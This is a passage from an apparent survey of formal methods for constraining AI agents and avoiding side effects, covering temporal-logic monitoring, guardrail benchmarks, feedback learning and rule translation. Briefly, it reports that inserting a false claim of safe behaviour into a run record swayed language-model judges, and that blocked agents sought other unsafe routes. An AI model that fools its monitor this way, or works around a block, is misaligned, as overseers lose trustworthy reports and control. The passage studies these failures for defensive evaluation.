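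RAS-Eval's propositions describe tool calls, their results and the state of the computer, such as whether a certain file exists. During a run, the software records which propositions are true at every event. It then builds a transition system with a single path, whose last state repeats forever, and a model checker tests each formula on that path. Some formulas describe what the agent must do to complete the task, and others describe a forbidden effect, such as overwriting a protected file.

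Recording the state throughout the run matters because damage can be temporary. A script may create an unauthorised directory that a later step deletes, much like the robot that breaks the vase and replaces it. Fu and colleagues measured how many forbidden effects an evaluator misses when it has less information:

| What the evaluator observes | Attack tasks with a detected forbidden effect |
|---|---|
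| Tool calls and the computer's state throughout | 93.8% |
| Tool calls and the computer's final state | 73.9% |
| Tool calls only | 47.0% |

This is good evidence that rules about calls miss a large share of the calls' effects. The rates don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the attacks until they worked on several models.

Many evaluations instead ask another language model to judge the run. Fu and colleagues tested two such judges by editing the written record in four ways, such as adding a sentence claiming that the agent had behaved safely, while leaving the agent's actions the same. One judge changed its security verdict after at least one of these edits in 25% of cases, and the other, which could inspect the files itself, did so in 41%. The LTL verdicts never changed, because they depend only on the recorded events and states. Each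 LTL check took about 0.3 seconds, while the faster judge took at least 37 seconds per run.

### When blocking costs task success

Blocking an action can prevent a violation and still leave the task undone. In the shop tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the unrestricted agent broke the policy in 7% of tasks, and Agent-C raised safe success by 3.9 percentage points. In the airline tests, the unrestricted agent broke the policy in 30% of tasks, but Agent-C raised safe success by only 1.5 points, so on balance most of the runs it made compliant still failed at the task.

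The other guardrails that Kamath and colleagues tested mostly did worse than Agent-C. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call against the written policy. With Qwen3-32B in the shop tasks, it raised the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the policy from 38% to 77%, but safe success fell from 26% to 10%. In one case they examined, DynaGuard rejected many calls and still allowed a violation. AgentSpec, which checks calls against formal rules, did better: the agent obeyed the policy in 84% of tasks, and safe success was 37%. In the airline tasks, AgentSpec's safe success was slightly higher than Agent-C's (38.7% compared with 35.8%), although the agent obeyed the policy in only 79% of tasks.

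RAS-Eval's tests of defences show a similar drawback. ClawGuard blocks tool calls that violate its rules. In the table, task completion is the average share of a task's completion formulas that the agent satisfied. Secure completion counts this share only if no forbidden effect occurred.

| Model | Defence | Forbidden effect occurred | Task completion | Secure completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | none | 93.8% | 87.4% | 4.8% |
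| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ClawGuard | 81.6% | 78.9% | 12.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | none | 43.9% | 81.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | ClawGuard | 33.5% | 74.5% | 50.0% |

ClawGuard prevented some harm, but the agents also completed less of their work. With GLM-5.2, the net gain in secure completion was less than 4 points.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss the "verifier tax" in a review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. In the most extreme result, from a study on τ-bench, a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents tended to find another unsafe way to proceed.

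Agent-C's much higher success on the same benchmark shows that this loss is avoidable. Agent-C probably does better partly because it checks every call against all the rules and lets the model try again. But the two studies may also use different models and rules, so the comparison can't show how much these two features matter.

The survey rates run-time monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules, and reports a 65% reduction in unsafe actions in one study of household agents. The survey also finds that the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Agent-C appears to go further, since its theorem covers a whole run, though it doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task. Dantas and colleagues gave the lowest evidence rating to seven of nine main claims about the field, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

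### Which rules the benchmarks test

A perfect score on τ-bench would be strong evidence about side effects only if its rules covered them. The 34 tasks with forbidden requests show what Agent-C had to prevent:

| What the rule concerns | Shop | Airline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is and what belongs to her | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Whether the request is eligible, and how she pays | 10 | 15 | 25 |
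| Damage outside the shop's or airline's records | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nine identity tasks fit temporal logic well, because the agent must establish who the customer is before it does anything else. Most of the other 25 depend on a fact that the agent can look up when it makes the call, such as whether the shop has already delivered an order. They need access to the database more than they need temporal operators. Violations can harm people, for instance if the agent cancels a stranger's flight, but the policy writers anticipated each kind and wrote a rule against it.

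RAS-Eval comes closer to addressing side effects. It forbids two broad classes of effects: leaks of private data, and unwanted changes to the computer, such as overwritten files or unauthorised files left behind. Many of these changes are unrelated to the user's task, but an attacker causes them, and the benchmark defines each forbidden effect before the run. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas don't cover arbitrary risky behaviour, and say that existing agent benchmarks share this limit.

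So neither benchmark measures side effects that no rule covers. RAS-Eval's method also makes such side effects difficult to measure. Recording the whole state of a computer after every step would be impractical, so the software observes only what the formulas refer to. If an agent deletes a photograph that no formula refers to, the deletion may not appear in the recorded trace.

An evaluator could look for such changes by comparing all the files after the run with those from a run in which the agent did nothing. This would miss temporary damage but would not require a list of harms. *Task Success Is Not Enough* measured something similar by counting changes that users had not authorised. Researchers could make the same count for agents with and without temporal rules to find out how many side effects the rules fail to prevent.

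## Environments that cannot be fully described in advance

An evaluator can compare all the files on a computer before and after a run because the operating system keeps a list of them. No such list exists for an office, so the designer has to choose which facts the specification can refer to, what software will detect those facts from cameras and other sensors, and how long to check them. A side effect can be missed because the specification has no term for it, the software fails to detect it, or it occurs outside the period checked.

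### Four gaps in a description

Suppose the long delivery route crosses a pale rug, and the robot has just come in from the rain. It leaves a muddy track, but the vocabulary contains only *delivered*, *vase*, *door* and *apple*, so the trace is the same as if the rug were clean. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) discusses a similar robot that pushes a box over a rug because its model covers only what matters for pushing boxes quickly. A robot also ignores a vase that its formula omits, but a designer who notices can add the vase. She cannot write a rule about the rug, even if she notices the mud, because the vocabulary has no proposition for it. In a similar case in Florida, a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house, as Saisubramanian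 and colleagues recount in their earlier overview.

A proposition in the vocabulary can also be assigned the wrong value. In theory, the function $L$ gives the label of each state, but a robot's software has to estimate the label from camera images. The same overview describes a vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and locked onto it. A rule against touching people would not have stopped the machine, because it had classified her hair as dust. Users can misjudge labels too. Klassen and colleagues point out that people who did not design the vocabulary may not know how small an object must be before a learned predicate called *small* applies to it.

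Temporal operators make labelling errors worse, because one wrong label can permanently determine whether a formula is judged satisfied or violated. A single false report that the vase is broken moves the automaton for $G\,\mathit{vase}$ into Broken, which it never leaves, and a single false report of a delivery permanently satisfies $F\,\mathit{delivered}$. If each label is wrong with probability 0.001, independently of the others, a run of 1,000 labels contains at least one error with probability $1-0.999^{1000}\approx0.63$. The designer can remove most random errors by requiring several identical readings in a row before a label changes, but this does not remove systematic errors, such as a camera's consistent failure to detect a glass vase.

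Even a good vocabulary of propositions with reliable sensors goes out of date. For example, a visitor might leave her laptop on the corridor floor when the vocabulary has no proposition to describe it.

Finally, an effect may arrive after the check has ended. For example, the robot might brush against a water pipe, causing a drip that rots the floorboards four months later. Schimpf and Fluri give another example in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*: destroyed satellites, which leave debris in orbit. The delivery traces exclude such delayed effects by convention, because their last label repeats forever. The operator $G$ has no time limit, but it applies only to the labels the model supplies. Simulating a longer period helps only while the predictions stay accurate. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly, an error of one millimetre that doubles every day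 exceeds a kilometre after 20 days.

### Rules about every object

First-order temporal logic looks like the natural remedy for the laptop. It replaces propositions with predicates, such as $\mathit{intact}(x)$, and adds the quantifiers $\forall x$ ("for every object $x$") and $\exists x$ ("for some object $x$"). Weld and Etzioni's constraints also contained variables, but they protected only facts that were true at the start. To cover later arrivals, the designer can write

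$$G\,\forall x\,\big(\mathit{intact}(x)\to G\,\mathit{intact}(x)\big).$$

The formula means that at every moment, whatever is intact stays intact. The outer $G$ has to come before the quantifier, because otherwise the quantifier covers only the objects that exist at time 0. The order matters when the set of objects can grow, a case that *Monodic Temporal Resolution* describes as significant in both theory and practice. If the set is constant, the order makes no difference, but then the model must contain every future laptop from the beginning.

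A drawback of first-order temporal logic is that no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula is satisfiable. A formula can describe a computer with unlimited memory, using one object for each memory cell, and require that its program eventually stops. An algorithm that could decide whether every such formula is satisfiable would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The full logic doesn't even have a finite set of axioms from which all its valid formulas follow.

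Researchers recover decidability by restricting the formulas. In a monodic formula, every part that begins with a temporal operator has at most one free variable. The rule about intact objects qualifies, because $G\,\mathit{intact}(x)$ contains only $x$. A rule that objects must stay where they are,

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big(\mathit{on}(x,y)\to G\,\mathit{on}(x,y)\big),$$

does not, because $G\,\mathit{on}(x,y)$ contains two variables. So the designer can protect the condition of each object, but not how the objects are arranged, and a disturbed arrangement, such as a sorted pile of papers on the floor, may be exactly the side effect she wants to prevent.

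Monodic formulas still need a restriction on their non-temporal part. *A General Automata Model for First-Order Temporal Logics (Extended Version)* (2024) cites a result by Gabbay and colleagues that monodic formulas without equality are decidable if the non-temporal part comes from a decidable class. One such class allows only monadic predicates, which each describe a single object at a time. With $k$ of these predicates, there are at most $2^k$ kinds of object, and the language cannot distinguish two objects of the same kind. The two predicates *fragile* and *intact* give four kinds, so a short list of propositions such as "there is a broken fragile object" describes everything in the office.

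With equality, the designer could write "at most one glass is broken", which requires saying that two glasses are different objects. But *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* notes that if equality or functions are added to monodic formulas, generally no program can list all the valid ones. The paper adds that even with only monadic predicates, proofs are hard to automate for larger applications.

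These limits matter less for a robot that only has to check its current run. If it has detected 40 objects, it can test the rule on each one after every step, much as Agent-C tests rules with variables on a finite list of calls. Undecidability affects questions about all possible situations, such as whether two rules can ever conflict or whether a strategy works for any number of objects.

Quantifiers therefore extend a rule to new objects, but not to new ways of harming them. The robot may unplug the laptop without damaging it, causing the owner to lose unsaved work, for which the vocabulary has no predicate. Quantifying over all properties as well would forbid too much. Fodor calls every particle a "fridgeon" while his fridge is on, so switching the fridge off would change a property of every particle and violate the rule. The robot also has to recognise the laptop as an object separate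 from the floor, which again depends on the labelling software.

### Learning from feedback

If nobody can list the side effects before deployment, the agent may be able to learn about them afterwards. In a method from Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent starts with a model that is good enough for its task but omits side effects. It collects feedback, learns to predict a penalty for each action in each state, and then plans again, giving the task priority over the penalty. Like the method of Srivastava and colleagues, it allows some slack in task performance.

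Software can find the smallest slack that avoids every known side effect by solving the planning problem twice, once with all actions and once without the harmful ones. The slack is the difference between the two results. For example, suppose a rug lies on the middle route, which takes 3 steps, and the only alternative is the long route, which takes 5. The robot needs a slack of 2. If every route crosses the rug, the second problem has no solution, so no finite slack is enough.

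The researchers compared several kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the person does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | People seldom know an exact penalty |
| Strict approval | Rejects every action with a side effect | The agent can't tell mild effects from severe ones |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe effects | The agent never learns about mild effects |
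| Corrections | Watches a run and replaces unacceptable actions | Somebody has to supervise constantly |
| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task a few times | The agent learns nothing about states the person doesn't visit |

The agent can also explore by itself in a simulator that reports penalties.

They tested these methods in box-pushing and driving domains similar to those of Srivastava and colleagues, with five layouts each. In box pushing, each action takes one unit of time, and pushing the box incurs a penalty of 10 on one kind of surface and 5 on another. In driving, a fast move costs 1 and a slow move costs 2, but driving fast through a puddle incurs a penalty of 10 near pedestrians and 5 elsewhere. With 500 samples, random queries and strict approval both reduced the penalties considerably, and corrections were also efficient. Demonstrations did not always minimise the penalties,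 even when the agent received extra demonstrations.

In these tests, the agent's state included the relevant facts, such as the surface under the box. When the researchers removed the surface type and left only whether the robot was pushing the box, the agent became worse at avoiding side effects. To see why, suppose a rug with a penalty of 10 covers a fifth of the floor. A learner that cannot tell the rug from the rest of the floor can at best predict an average penalty of 2 for every push. A detour around the rug takes more pushes, so the learner predicts a higher penalty for it than for the direct route.

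Feedback can reveal that a fact already recorded in the state matters, even if the designer never thought about it, but it cannot add a new fact to the state. The method also links each penalty to a single action and assumes that the harm appears immediately, so it would not connect the rotten floorboards with a bump four months earlier. If the person learns about the rug only by seeing a muddy track, the feedback comes too late to prevent that track. The method is limited to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical.

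An agent can avoid some of this damage by asking first. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent starts by assuming that it must not alter any feature whose importance is uncertain. If no plan works under that assumption, it asks a person which features it may alter. This protects the rug from the first muddy track only if the state includes a feature for the rug's cleanliness.

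### Rearranging the room

Someone who knows about the rug can simply move it. Saisubramanian and colleagues formalise this idea as environment shaping. The robot shares some sample runs of its best policy, and a person uses them to estimate the penalty. She then chooses the modification $\omega$ with the highest utility:

$$U(\omega)=\text{penalty before}-\text{penalty after}-\text{cost of }\omega.$$

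In the box-pushing test, each side effect has a penalty of 5, which a person can prevent by removing a rug or covering it with a protective sheet. The utility of either change is the penalty it avoids minus a deduction per unit of area, which is 0.4 for removing the rug and 0.2 for covering it. Suppose the rug has an area of 10 and the robot's route crosses three cells of it, each counted separately, so the penalty is 15. Covering the rug has a utility of $15-2=13$ and removing it has a utility of $15-4=11$, so the person should use the sheet. The robot's plan stays the same because its model doesn't contain the rug.

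In box pushing, with 24 possible modifications, at most five sample runs were enough to find one that avoided all side effects. In a driving domain with potholes, the method succeeded after ten runs when it considered every modification, but some side effects remained when it considered only four. Learning from feedback failed in both domains, partly because the agent's state lacked the relevant features.

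Shaping can prevent a side effect that the robot has no proposition for. But it depends on a person who notices the harm, can predict the robot's route from a few runs, and has the authority to change the room. The evidence comes from two small simulated domains that the researchers call proofs of concept. They also warn that a permanent modification may introduce new side effects or interfere with other tasks and agents.

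### Inferring rules from behaviour

People often follow rules that they never state. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, search for a temporal rule that demonstrations satisfy more often than random behaviour does. If $N$ demonstrations satisfy a candidate rule with frequency $q$, and random behaviour satisfies it with a lower probability $p$, the evidence for the rule grows with

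$$N\left(q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right).$$

Suppose ten demonstrations all leave the vase intact, and random behaviour does so half the time. The rule $G\,\mathit{vase}$ then scores $10\ln 2\approx6.9$, while a rule that nobody can break scores 0. But if all ten demonstrations follow the same path, and random behaviour follows it once in a thousand runs, a rule that requires exactly this path scores about 69. The designer therefore has to restrict the candidate rules or favour simple ones.

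Scobee and Sastry (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward and look for prohibitions that explain why people don't behave as the reward alone would predict. They assume that the probability of a path is proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$. If each step of a delivery has a reward of −1, the short, middle and long routes have probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The probability that five people all avoid the short route is then $0.295^5\approx0.002$. If a prohibition on breaking the vase removes the short route, the five demonstrations become about 450 times as likely.

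Both methods can learn that people protect the vase, but not why they avoid a route. If people avoid the short corridor because its lights are broken, the learner may still infer that entering it is forbidden. A missing proposition for the rug is less of an obstacle here. If the state includes the robot's position, the learner can forbid the cells where people never walk, although this rule fails if somebody moves the rug.

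The state of a room is also evidence of what people care about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah and colleagues, 2019) infers people's preferences from intact vases. Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that this inference relies on people having already arranged the environment to suit themselves. Suppose a careless person would break the vase on half of her errands and a careful one never would. The probability that the careless person would leave it intact for ten errands is $1/1024$. If a robot initially considers both kinds of person equally likely and finds the vase intact after ten errands, it should be 99.9% confident that the person is careful. By the same calculation, if a laptop has survived only one errand, the robot's confidence should rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

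A robot can infer people's preferences from the present state of a room without feedback, but it needs to know how their actions affect the room and how long they have been acting there. A vase on top of a cupboard would probably be intact whether or not anyone cared about it, so finding it intact is little evidence that anyone does. The present state also gives no direct evidence of how people would feel about damage that has never happened there, such as rotten floorboards.

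### Translating instructions into formulas

Software can also translate rules that people state in ordinary language. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, measured how often the resulting LTL formula differs in meaning from the intended one. They used 678 robot instructions that name places and objects, 1,992 sentences whose formulas have shapes absent from the training data, and 599 commands for a mine rover with 36 fixed propositions. The error rates below follow from their accuracy figures:

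| Translator | Named places and objects | New formula shapes | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.0% | 26.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.5% | 26.7% | 3.8% |
| Schön and colleagues' classifiers | 20.0% | 33.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 19.9% | 47.8% | 16.4% |

The two largest models had only one run each, so small differences between them mean little. All four did best on the rover, where the designers had fixed both the vocabulary and the types of command.

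For the rover, the classifier answers a fixed catalogue of questions about an instruction, such as whether there is a place to avoid and which place it is, then inserts the answers into formula templates. The resulting formulas are always well formed, but the share that are correct can't exceed the share of intended formulas that the catalogue can express. If the catalogue has no question about keeping things clean, an instruction to protect the rug will be mistranslated however good the classifier is.

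Requirements from real projects are harder to translate. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models from 2025 translate fifteen sentences from software requirement documents. Depending on the model, 63% to 83% of single attempts were correct. The most common errors were omitted content and badly formulated propositions.

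One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the translations were correct. A typical faulty formula had the form

$$G\big((a\land\neg e\land\neg h)\to X p\big),$$

where $a$ means that an automatic mode is active, $e$ and $h$ are the two exceptions, and $p$ means that the system permits an override. If $e$ is true, the left side is false and the formula requires nothing, so the system may permit an override exactly when the requirement forbids it. Adding $G((e\lor h)\to\neg X p)$ would restore the prohibition. This kind of error is particularly serious for side effects, because the translation preserves the permission and drops the safeguard.

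The fact that a formula is well-formed is only weak evidence that it is correct. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that, when instructions depended on context, its system produced well-formed formulas in 93.7% of cases but formulas with the intended meaning in only 27.8%. For the best configuration of one compact model in *LTLGuard* (2026), the figures were 92.8% and 67.1%. Dantas and colleagues warn that checking a plan against a wrong formula gives false assurance, because the software can report that an unsafe plan has no violations. No study in their review had an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

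Part of the measured error comes from the tests themselves. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) supplies the sentences for new formula shapes, and its human checkers rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases in the benchmark. These rewrites raised the models' average success by about 9 percentage points in one setting and 11 in the other. Success still fell as formulas became larger and their temporal operators more deeply nested.

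Statements about what somebody could bring about require a strategic logic such as ATL, and they also remain difficult to translate. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 44.5% without examples in its prompt and 68.1% with them. These scores are averages over six language-model judges, and the stricter judges rejected some faithful translations, so the true accuracy is probably higher.

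Small error rates add up in a long specification. If each of 30 rules has a 2.8% chance of being mistranslated and the errors are independent, the probability that all 30 are correct is $0.972^{30}\approx0.43$. Someone therefore has to review the formulas.

A perfect translation of "deliver the parcel" still contains nothing about the rug. A language model might well suggest "keep the rug clean" if asked what could go wrong. But the translation benchmarks score formulas only against the instruction, so they don't measure how many unstated conditions a model would find.

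### Guarantees relative to a model

Schimpf and Fluri argue that a method for avoiding side effects should provide guarantees before the agent first acts in the real world. A penalty that the agent learns during a warm-up period cannot provide them. A simulator may differ from the real office, and an agent that warms up in the office itself may cause damage before it has learned enough.

They add two further requirements. The method must work when the agent can observe only part of its environment, and it must not prevent every large effect, because some are necessary, as when a robot has to break a window to let someone escape from a fire. They conclude that relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task method all fall short, although attainable utility preservation has some useful partial guarantees. They support their case with arguments but no experiments.

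In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose an approach aimed at such guarantees. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The specification must exclude unwanted side effects, but it can rule out mud on the rug only if the world model represents both the rug and the mud.

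Critics doubt that anyone can obtain such models and specifications for open settings. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols and that the physical systems involved in the most serious threats are too complex to model in enough detail. Schimpf and Fluri's argument about observation supports this objection. They argue that even an agent with a complete set of human values could cause a catastrophe, because it cannot measure the present precisely enough to predict all the consequences of its actions.

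One reply is that an incomplete model can be adequate if it errs on the side of caution. A robot could treat every unrecognised object as fragile and stay half a metre away from it. This would protect the laptop without a model of laptops, but the robot might find no permitted route through a crowded corridor. It would also not protect the rug if the sensors classified the rug as floor.

Another reply is that a guarantee may leave some probability of harm. Suppose a proof shows that harm has a probability of at most 0.1% if the model is adequate, and the probability that the model is inadequate is at most 5%. Then

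$$P(\text{harm})\le 0.001+0.05=5.1\%.$$

The proof neither establishes nor reduces the 5%, which makes up nearly all of this bound. That figure has to come from tests and from people's judgement about what the model omits. The reply therefore makes the proposal more realistic, but most of the critics' objection still applies in an ordinary office.

By 2026, verification of AI agents had progressed most for systems that could be fully described in advance. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that turns an agent's program into a graph and checks it before the agent runs. The check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Among 18 workflows, it found structural defects in 27% and violations of a human-approval policy in 55%. But the workflow has to be finite and fixed in advance, whereas most deployed agents choose their steps as they go. The verified systems in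 the survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and none of the studies applied model checking to realistic long tasks, which may involve hundreds of actions.

These results support the proposal for systems whose designers decide what the system can do. Designers can sometimes achieve this for deliveries by changing the building. If parcels travel in a lift with its own shaft, the designers need to model only the shaft, the doors and the motor, because the lift will not encounter a rug or a visitor's laptop.
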